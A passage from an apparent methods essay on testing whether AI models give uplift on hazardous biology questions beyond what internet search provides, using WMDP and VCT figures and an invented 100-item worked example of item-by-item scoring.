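Testers have to remove the multiple-choice options because they make the correct answer too easy to guess. *Deep Ignorance* reports that choosing the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP's biology questions. Three large models scored between 50% and 55% when given only the options. A searcher could also search for each option and see which one brought up a match. Some questions make no sense without their options, such as those that ask which of four statements is best, and testers would have to rewrite or drop them. *Deep Ignorance* set aside 197 of the 1,273 biology questions for this reason.

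The searchers should be novices if the test is meant to inform a threshold about novices. Several people should try each item, because one person's failure may be bad luck. Someone who knows the answer, but not how the model did, should then judge whether any passage they find establishes that answer.

In a hypothetical test of 100 items, 80 can be answered by searching the internet. The model answers 72 of those 80 correctly and 8 of the other 20.

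| Invented example | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search settled the item | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Search did not settle it | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| All items | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The model scores 80% overall. Its accuracy is 90% on the searchable items and 40% on the others, which contribute only 8 of the 80 points.

The searchers and the model both score 80%, but someone who searched first and asked the model only about the 20 unsettled items could reach 88%. Comparing only the totals would miss this possible gain. The 88% figure assumes that the person understands every passage, knows when a search has failed and accepts the model's answers on the remaining items. Someone who copied the model's answer to every question would get 80%, the same as by searching.

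The 8 points can't be calculated from the totals alone. If search and the model each got 80 items right, the model could have correctly answered anywhere from none to all of the 20 items that search left unsettled. The same totals could therefore come from a model that only repeats what search can find or from one that also answers every item search can't settle.

With only 20 items, the model's 40% score has a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If search also failed on a fifth of the 1,076 WMDP biology questions that work without answer options, that would leave about 215 items, and the margin would shrink to between 6 and 7 points.

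### What the item-by-item test would miss

An item counts as settled whether the searcher needed one minute or the whole half hour. If the 80 settled items took 20 minutes each, finding the answers would take almost 27 hours, while a model might answer them all in a few minutes. The 8-point figure doesn't reflect the time saved. Testers could record the time for each item and repeat the analysis with several time limits. A longer limit would probably move some items into the settled group, which would show whether the model supplies knowledge that people can't find or that they find slowly.

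The test also doesn't measure synthesis, because it treats each item as a separate problem. A model that combined the facts into workable steps would help people even if they could find every fact by searching. Measuring this help requires tasks in which people combine facts, with and without the model, as in the planning trials.

Because every item supplies the question, a model's help in working out what to ask wouldn't appear in either group of items.

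None of the hazard tests discussed above has results published in this form, although someone may have run such a test elsewhere. Han and colleagues used the closest method. They scored leaked and unleaked questions separately, but they sorted questions by whether an agent found a copy of the test, not by whether a person could find the answer in an ordinary source.

On VCT, the split would probably change little. Novices answered so few of its questions with only the internet that nearly all of the questions might count as unsettled, and the model's score on those would be close to its overall score. The result is much harder to predict for WMDP, which has no human baseline. *Deep Ignorance* notes that Li and colleagues didn't disclose which paper each question came from, so testers would have to run the searches instead of looking up the source.
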